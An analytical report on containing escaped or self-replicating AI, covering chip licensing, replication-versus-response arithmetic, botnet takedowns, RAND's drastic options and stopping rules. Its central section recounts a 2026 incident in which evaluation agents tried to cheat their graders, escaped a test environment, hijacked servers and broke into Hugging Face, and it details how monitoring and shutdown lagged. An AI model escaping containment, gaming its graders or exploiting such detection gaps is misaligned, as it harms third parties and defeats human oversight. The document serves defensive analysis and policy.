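A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-export bills that lawmakers want in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, which would give owners time to move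 chips.

Licensed chips would be the strongest way to deny hardware to a copy. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. If the issuer refused to renew a chip's licence, the chip would stop, whether a copy had rented it, stolen it or broken into it. The issuer would still need to know which chips to refuse, unless it was prepared to stop all of them.

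The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If licences last 30 days, a chip that is refused renewal at a random point in the cycle keeps running for another 15 days on average. A copy that makes one new copy a day would make 15 in that time. A one-day licence would cut the average to half a day, but every legitimate user would depend on a daily renewal, and a fault in the licensing system could halt much of the world's AI.

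The CNAS idea remains a proposal, and the Chip Security Act would not require it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that CNAS thinks they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. Even then, existing chips would keep working without a licence. If every new chip needed one and the world's stock doubled each year, unlicensed chips would fall to a quarter of the total after two years, but there would still be about as many as today, enough for millions of small copies.

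### Few owners, but ever smaller models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by tracking the material, and the paper proposes that they also track high-end chips and keep them from rogue actors. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a government could reach most of it by contacting a handful of companies. Sales are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

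There is a strong argument that a frontier-scale copy would struggle to run unnoticed. Few organisations have 64 connected H100s that nobody would miss, and the cost of renting that many would be hard to overlook. Owners of large clusters also have the staff and the financial motive to notice unauthorised use.

The five companies have much less control over a model that runs on one GPU. Suppose that they detect and stop every copy on their machines within half a day, that copies elsewhere last 30 days, and that new copies are distributed in proportion to computing power, 71% of which the five companies hold. The average copy then lasts (0.71 × 0.5) + (0.29 × 30), or about nine days. The population shrinks only if each copy takes longer than that to make another, so it would grow if each copy made one new copy a week. If copies could also run on gaming cards, the five companies' share of possible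 hosts would be even smaller.

The size of frontier models protects defenders only until small models catch up, and on replication the lag has been short. When Air and colleagues published their results on 7 May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B had already matched GPT-5.4, released in March, but was still far behind Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The small model was therefore about two months behind one leading developer and more than two months behind the other.

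This comparison is rough because each rate comes from only a few dozen runs, and the Claude and GPT models used different agent software and installed a larger model. Air and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B on data-centre GPUs. They point out that it is below the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top gaming card, but at 16 bits its weights would not fit on a 32-gigabyte card. A quantised version would fit but might replicate less reliably. The gap between small and frontier models may also be wider on harder targets.

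Even so, the lag looks short compared with the time needed to change hardware. If small models keep catching up within a year, a gaming card will be able to run a model that replicates as well as today's best before the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline, even if Congress passes the bill this month. Controls on large clusters can still keep the newest and most capable models from spreading during that time. Containing small models depends most on the fastest measures in the table and on the cooperation of people who own machines that no cloud provider controls.

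## Stopping a model inside its developer's systems: OpenAI in July 2026

A model on its developer's machines should be the easiest kind to stop, because one company controls those machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They had been on the internet for 11.5 days before an alert led OpenAI's staff to them. The staff took another 5.5 hours to begin stopping the runs, and ten days to shut down the last version they found.

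### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test, called ExploitGym, would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents tried to cheat by looking for the answers online, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

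The intrusion was not self-replication. OpenAI does not report that any weights left its systems or that any agent tried to copy itself. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a small script that checked for new commands every five seconds. The script contained no model, so the intrusion depended throughout on models that OpenAI could have switched off.

The incident therefore gives no replication rate, but it gives a detection delay and a shutdown delay, which the earlier calculations had to assume. Both delays would probably be longer for an AI that was hiding from the staff. OpenAI found that its models had tried to fool the programs that graded them, but found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers.

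| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action in the attack on Hugging Face |
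| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another monitoring alert at OpenAI leads to the discovery |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report the whole family of research models shut down |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more model from the family |

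Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the decision of 27 June or the shutdown after 19 July.

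### The alert that did not stop the run

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied software to the test environment. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected network scanning the next day. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

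OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The alert may have looked routine because a test of hacking skills might be expected to produce some network scanning, whereas scanning on a payroll server would be alarming.

Two days later, the agents became able to run their own code on the server. They kept their access until late on 4 July, when their heavy use made the server fail. Staff investigating the failure found the unauthorised accounts eight days after the first alert, and nearly all of that delay came from judging the alert harmless.

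Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages through the server. But during the clean-up on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or how much the communication mattered.

The clean-up closed the route the agents had used in June. Staff removed a password many test runs had shared, and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the next day. About 47 hours after the rebuild, the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the same software. This resembles recontamination, except that the agents regained access to a machine without copying themselves onto it.

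### Eleven and a half days without an alert

From 8 July, the main delay was in detecting the agents. They were on the internet for 11.5 days before the alert of 19 July, not much less than the 14-day median for the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The intruders in those break-ins were usually outsiders, whereas OpenAI was running these agents itself.

Unusual requests to OpenAI's own systems for managing identities and permissions triggered the alert six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI was investigating what its models had done inside its own systems when it discovered that they had also attacked Hugging Face.

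Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Its security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones, and a combination of warnings revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). About 58 hours passed between the time the agents first saw internal data and their last recovered action. The company does not say how much of that time passed before it noticed the intrusion and how much it took to remove the agents.

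Even that was slow compared with the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They did this over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends.

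Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including preparations outside its own systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, the highest of which was 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

Investigators could hardly read such a log by hand during an emergency, so Hugging Face had AI agents analyse it. The analysis took hours, when Hugging Face would have expected it to take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers used in their replication tests, on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

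### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already removed the intruder but did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

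Tracing the source therefore took seven days from the end of the attack. Most of that time passed before OpenAI noticed the problem, and its staff made the connection within about a day of the alert. They might have made it sooner if they had checked their own test runs when they read Hugging Face's disclosure, which described an autonomous agent that seemed to be built on security-research software.

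In another case, in June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, but the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### Ten days to finish the shutdown

After the alert on 19 July, the agents kept working for five hours and 34 minutes before staff began stopping the runs. In the first two hours and 40 minutes, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An hour and a quarter later, they had full control of one of the machines that the test environment ran on. An agent solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before staff stepped in.

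In the first hours of 20 July, after stopping the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked any new ExploitGym run from starting. By 23 July, staff reported that every job using the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked the weights.

The reported shutdown was incomplete. On 29 July, staff shut down another *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI also says it halted all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, but doesn't explain what was still running after the 23rd. The longest delay in this last stage was in completing the shutdown, even though OpenAI owned every machine involved.

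### The 30-minute rule and the September failure

OpenAI first paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then introduced. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

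OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule is aimed at the mistake of 27 June, when the on-call staff confirmed that something unusual was happening and let it continue. Under the new rule, the run stops unless somebody can clear it. But people still have to apply the rule, and they could dismiss real behaviour as a false alarm because it looks harmless. The June alert also came from an ordinary security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule as part of its new monitoring of models.

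Some false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, which OpenAI can accept because the work is its own. A cloud provider that applied the same rule to its customers' machines would find the interruptions harder to justify.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have been at least nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July. But an attack is easier to detect once you have studied it, so an incident in September was a better test.

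On 20 September, another research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The new monitoring had cut detection time from days to minutes, so most of the delay now came from the shutdown.

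OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI resumed training after tightening its security controls, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

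OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system fails, which should guard against one way an automatic shutdown could go wrong. A complete list of running jobs should make it harder to overlook a little-used checkpoint like the one staff found on 29 July.

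### The measured delays against the replication rates

The next table shows how many new copies one self-replicating AI would make in each of these periods. The example is hypothetical, because OpenAI's models made no copies of themselves. The last row combines the 30-minute alert target, the 30 minutes allowed for a decision and the 35 seconds for the halt.

| Response | Time | At one copy a week | At one copy a day | At nine copies a day |
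|---|---|---|---|---|
| July: internet access to first runs stopped | 11.7 days | 1.7 | 11.7 | 106 |
| July: alert to first runs stopped | 5.6 hours | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| September: escape to manual stop | about 2.8 hours | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's current targets | about 1 hour | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Containment requires each copy to make fewer than one other, on average, before it is stopped. The full July delay would therefore have been too long even if each copy made only one a week and every machine was monitored. It is also longer than the 10.5 days that a team cleaning 1,000 machines a day would have to contain a population that doubles daily. The half-day response assumed earlier was therefore optimistic for July, when nearly all the delay came before the alert. In September, OpenAI would have easily contained an AI making one copy a day, but would have narrowly failed to contain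 one making nine a day.

OpenAI has not yet shown in a published incident that it can meet the one-hour target. The hour starts when monitoring detects something, so any delay in detection would add to the total time. The 35-second halt shortens only the last step, and it would have saved little time on 19 July if staff spent most of those five and a half hours working out what was happening.

Halting agents faster also doesn't remove what they leave behind. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a research model that had played no part in the earlier attack. They regained administrator access with a stolen key that earlier agents had left in readable storage, so stopping the earlier runs would not have kept them out. Staff still have to find any keys, accounts and scripts that agents left, some of which may be on other companies' machines.

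OpenAI's monitoring would also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It requires monitoring only for training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The detectors read a model's internal activity, which OpenAI can do because it runs the model. The owner of a hijacked server would first have to discover that a model was running on it.

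## Shutting down copies on machines that belong to others

Somebody who finds a copy on another company's server usually has no right to access the machine, and the owner may ignore a warning. Police forces and security companies have long had the same problem with *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that criminals or spies control remotely. Their record against botnets is the best evidence of how fast officials can clean machines they don't own, and how much they miss.

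### What four botnet removals left behind

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Each day, infected machines used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. An industry group worked out the formula and took over or blocked the addresses. As a result, the worm's creators lost contact with most of the machines in 2009, but each machine stayed infected until somebody removed the worm.

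*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up from connections to those addresses. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

If few cleaned machines caught the worm again, the average infection lasted about two years. The earlier calculations assumed that a copy on an unwatched machine would last only 30 days. An AI whose copies lasted two years could keep its numbers steady if each copy made one more in that time. An owner would probably notice a model that kept the GPU busy sooner than a worm with no instructions, but a copy could be found well before two years and still last much longer than 30 days.

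Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. Providers may have seen little reason to act on a worm that had lost its controllers. But about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records, so the neglected machines were open to other attackers. (Shared and changing addresses make that figure imprecise.)

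Police later began sending removal instructions through the malware's own channels, which was faster. One of the largest operations of this kind targeted Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware. Around 26 January 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, foreign police working with the FBI replaced Emotet on some of its servers with a file of their own, which infected computers then downloaded as an update. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2021) counts about 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding nine and a half months.

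The police file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that German police completed the removal with a command that uninstalled the malware at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* estimates that the command reached roughly one million computers.

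In August 2023, the FBI redirected the traffic of another botnet, Qakbot, through its own servers and told infected computers to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2023) reports over 700,000 infected computers. That figure is a running total for July 2019 to August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). The operation cleaned far fewer computers, in the tens of thousands according to Krebs on Security (2023).

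The PlugX operation removed a spying tool used by hackers sponsored by the Chinese government. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the tool's control server in September 2023 and that French police had control of the server by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no harm, then used it on about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025).

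| Botnet | Legal authority | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Legal control of web addresses | Six years and counting in 2014 | Nearly a million infected machines |
| Emotet | Foreign police powers, an FBI warrant | Three months from first police file to removal | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
| Qakbot | US court orders to remove it and seize servers | Removal under way when announced | Other malware, and computers that did not connect |
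| PlugX | Nine US warrants, plus agreements abroad | 16 months from discovery to the last warrant's expiry | Infections in countries that did not take part |

The American warrants covered only computers in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports disinfection in ten other countries under a legal framework, with 59,475 removal commands aimed at 5,539 internet addresses. Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware* reports that PlugX had infected computers in more than 170 countries.

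Criminals can also start again after a takedown. Emotet was spreading again by November 2021, and Qakbot by December 2023, less than four months after the FBI's operation against it.

Since 2016, a US federal rule has let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate warrant for each machine. The rule applies to investigations of computer crime, so if an AI had spread without any person directing it, a court might first have to decide whether there was a crime to investigate.

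### Why an uninstall order would not reach a self-sufficient copy

Each computer that police cleaned contacted a server they could take over, and ran any command the server sent. Police therefore didn't have to break into the computers, and one command could clean thousands of them, including ones whose owners nobody had identified.

A self-sufficient copy runs its own model, so there may be no central server for police to seize, and the model can ignore an order to delete itself. Even with a warrant, police would need a way into each host, such as the owner's help or the flaw the copy used to get in, if it was still open.

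Some outbreaks would still have a weak point. In the Toronto prototype, infected machines without a GPU depended on an infected machine that had one. Someone who releases an AI to steal money or secrets will want to hear from it, so they may run a server that the copies contact. Seizing that server might not stop any copies, but its records could show where many of them are, as Emotet's servers did.

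The closest precedent for shutting down copies that have no central server is Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. Each infected device stored the malware and passed it on, and the devices exchanged instructions directly. In late 2023, someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program.

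About two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*). Another team's average for 2022, before the update, was about 17,000. No new versions or instructions appeared during the study, so nobody seems to be running Mozi any more.

Infections lasted a median of about ten hours and a mean of about two days, yet the number of active infections stayed roughly level. This implies an R of about 1, with some 6,000 new infections a day replacing those that ended. Some of these were probably reinfections of the same devices. The removal update had cleaned devices without closing the flaws that let Mozi in.

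Mohammed and colleagues suggest targeting 710 unusually well-connected devices, which 97% of the others had listed as contacts at some point. That could disrupt communication across the botnet, but it probably wouldn't stop the spread by itself, because every other device would still have the malware and could pass it on.

An AI would find far fewer suitable hosts than Mozi, because Mozi runs on devices much too weak for a capable model. But Mozi relies on a fixed list of old flaws, the newest from 2022, while an AI could look for new ones.

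### From a warning to a nuclear explosion

Defenders who cannot send an uninstall order have other options. The table puts them in order, from the narrowest to the most drastic.

| Measure | Who acts, and by what right | Speed | Side effects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | Anyone; the owner has the authority | Hours to years | Almost none | Owner does nothing |
| Disconnect the machine | Internet or cloud provider, under its contract | Minutes, once it decides | Customer loses service | Copy keeps running and may spread locally |
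| Clean it remotely | Police, with a warrant | Months in past cases | Possible damage to the machine | No way in, or machine is abroad |
| Release a program that hunts copies | A government; no clear authority abroad | Possibly hours or days | Crashes and heavy traffic on clean machines | Misses copies or gets out of control |
| Cut off a region's network or power | National government, under emergency powers | Hours | Disrupts hospitals, payments and transport | Copies survive elsewhere |
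| Shut down the global internet | No single authority | A day or more | The same disruption worldwide | Traffic finds other routes |
| Damage electronics from space | A nuclear-armed government | Hours or longer | Wrecked power grids, risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield the computers |

Disconnecting a machine from the internet is the most promising of the narrow measures because a provider can do it without the owner's help. A copy on a disconnected machine keeps running but can't spread over the internet. However, false alarms would cut off innocent customers. In the earlier example of a test on a million servers, disconnecting every server that set off the alarm would have cut off 99 copies and about 1,000 clean servers.

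### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), to try to clean up other people's computers. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

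Welchia did a great deal of damage anyway. It sent out so many test messages to find new machines that it clogged networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also disrupted Air Canada's check-in system. Many of the computers it entered had never been infected with Blaster, so their owners got the traffic and restarts without any benefit.

Releasing Welchia was also illegal. In the United States, as in most countries, breaking into a computer is a crime even if the intruder means to repair it. Police can get a warrant, but in the Emotet and Qakbot operations they touched only what the criminals had installed, not the owners' files. They could tell which computers were infected because those computers connected to the botnet's control servers. A program like Welchia has to enter a machine to find out whether it is infected, so most of the machines it breaks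 into may be clean and in countries where no court has authorised the entry.

Suppose such a program entered a million servers to remove 100 copies, and crashed one server in 1,000. It would crash 1,000 servers, or ten for every copy it removed. If the million servers held 10,000 copies, it would crash one server for every ten copies removed, which a government might accept in an emergency.

Software makers can legally do something similar through updates that owners have already agreed to receive. Microsoft distributes a malware removal tool with Windows updates. The tool did not eradicate Conficker, partly because the worm disabled updates on the machines it infected. Even so, an update can reach millions of home computers without breaking into any of them, which no police operation has done.

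### RAND's three global options

Vermeer (2025) examines drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, could survive without human maintainers, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. This rules out cutting power to particular data centres or segmenting networks.

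One option is to build specialised AI to fight the rogue one, and Vermeer describes two kinds. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be good enough at breaking into systems to defeat the rogue AI while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that both are possible at once, because the restrictions that keep it safe could also cause it to lose. Its main advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find.

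He also considers three ways to shut down the internet. The first is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes they announce, which tell other networks how to reach them. If they all did this at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these operators are outside the United States, and automatic systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it.

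Governments have shut down internet access within their own borders. In January 2011, Egypt's internet providers withdrew nearly all of their routes on government orders, and the country stayed largely offline for about five days. In the United States, a law that predates the internet lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Neither power extends to networks abroad.

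Another way is to switch off the root of the *domain name system*, which translates names such as those of websites into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer considers this the more tractable target. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI that had stored the numeric addresses wouldn't need to look them up.

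Physically disconnecting the internet would involve over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and direct links between companies would still carry some. All three methods would slow the AI's spread without removing any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

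The last option is to explode a nuclear weapon in space, creating a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* that damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Nobody knows how much equipment such a pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and many data centres have similar protection. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

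Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He thinks specialised AI has the best chance of the three, although it is still speculative. Governments should therefore concentrate on preventing such a crisis and agree in advance on how they would respond together.

### Smaller outbreaks

Vermeer's conclusion is convincing for the AI he describes, which could reroute its own traffic and defeat other programs. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments were far less capable, so several of his objections apply less strongly to them. For example, an AI that downloads its weights from a public site might well stop spreading if it could not look up the site's address.

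But a global internet shutdown is a poor choice in a smaller outbreak, because the benefit shrinks along with the threat. If each copy makes one new copy a week, a day without the internet prevents only about 15% growth, which is too little to justify the disruption. If each copy makes nine a day, the shutdown takes effect too late, because the number of copies could in theory multiply several thousandfold in the day it takes for most lookups to fail.

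Cutting off one company or one data centre is much more practical. It can take effect in minutes, the harm is limited, and staff can clean the machines while they are isolated. Vermeer writes that when authorities can identify specific targets, options such as cutting the power would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

Hunting programs also look more promising in smaller outbreaks. Inside a company that has given permission, a scanner only has to recognise the agent software or the weights on machines where it already has administrator access. It doesn't have to break in, copy itself or defeat a superior opponent. That leaves the machines whose owners don't know about the infection or don't care. For those, the Conficker figures are a better guide than anything in Vermeer's paper. Officials had neutralised that worm and had free tools to remove it, but infections remained after six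 years of effort.

### Who would give the order

RAND has also tested how officials might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times with different participants, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

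In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The participants' choices in the first half depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, and wrongly blaming China might have made an enemy of the country whose help they most needed.

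Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The participants also wanted things they believed the government lacked, including a way to shut down selected systems, a list of what to unplug first, communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing.

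The exercise shows what experienced people would ask for, but not whether those measures would work. It also made attribution easier than it might be in a real incident, because the organisers announced the answer after a week. Tracing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face took about a week from the end of the attack, even though the company whose models were responsible cooperated. If each copy of an AI made new copies at a rate of one a day, one copy could become about 1,100 in a week.

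Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, mandatory incident reporting and regular drills. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can clear an alert within 30 minutes is a threshold of this kind, but it covers only OpenAI's own systems.

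Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of response:

| Class | Typical measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | At most one facility, such as a data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down networks or groups of data centres, international action | Serious restrictions on infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Accepts catastrophic harm to prevent something worse |

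He thinks governments should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. The threatened damage must be larger if officials are unsure the incident is real. Suppose cutting off a region's internet for a day would cost $500 million, and officials think there is a 10% chance a reported outbreak is real. The cut would be worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $5 billion of damage from a real outbreak.

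Gruetzemacher also recommends *circuit breakers* for cases where AI systems interact in a harmful way that nobody intended. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against an AI that resists control, he recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Lifting a network shutdown while copies survive would let the outbreak start again.

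The classes don't fit a self-replicating AI well. Gruetzemacher's scenarios include a "swarm" of modestly capable copies spread across clouds and home devices, and he warns that Class 1 measures may not reach copies on consumer hardware. But an early outbreak would probably call for a response like the PlugX operation, which cleaned thousands of machines in many places without restricting any infrastructure. Such a response fits neither class, because Class 0 is limited to a single facility and Class 1 starts with restrictions on infrastructure.

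Lawmakers have started to address loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate. The California law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

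These reports would help officials learn that an AI has escaped from a developer's systems. They would help less if a small open-weight model were spreading, because its original developer may know nothing about it. Neither law authorises anyone to remove an AI from someone else's computer, so doing so in the United States would still require the owner's consent or a warrant.

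## Deciding that no copy is left

Before officials reconnect a network they cut off during an outbreak, staff have to judge whether they have removed every copy or have only stopped finding them. People who clear islands of invasive animals face the same problem and have worked out much of the mathematics.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a weekly search has a 30% chance of finding a copy if one is there. The chance that 13 searches in a row all miss it is 0.7^13, or just under 1%. The chance that a copy remains after those searches find nothing also depends on how likely a copy was before they began. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, call confusing these two probabilities the inverse fallacy.

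Let π be the prior probability that a copy remains and *p* the chance that one search finds it. Staff can get *n* empty searches in two ways. Either a copy remains and every search misses it, with probability π(1 − *p*)^*n*, or no copy remains, with probability 1 − π. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a copy remains is the share of the total that comes from missed copies:

P(copy remains) = π(1 − *p*)^*n* / (π(1 − *p*)^*n* + 1 − π)

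With π = 0.5 and *p* = 0.3, this is 1.4% after 12 weeks and 0.96% after 13. The fallacy gives nearly the right answer here because the prior was even. If staff had started 90% sure that a copy remained, 13 empty weeks would leave a probability of 8%.

The next table uses the formula to show how many empty weeks it takes to bring the probability below 1%.

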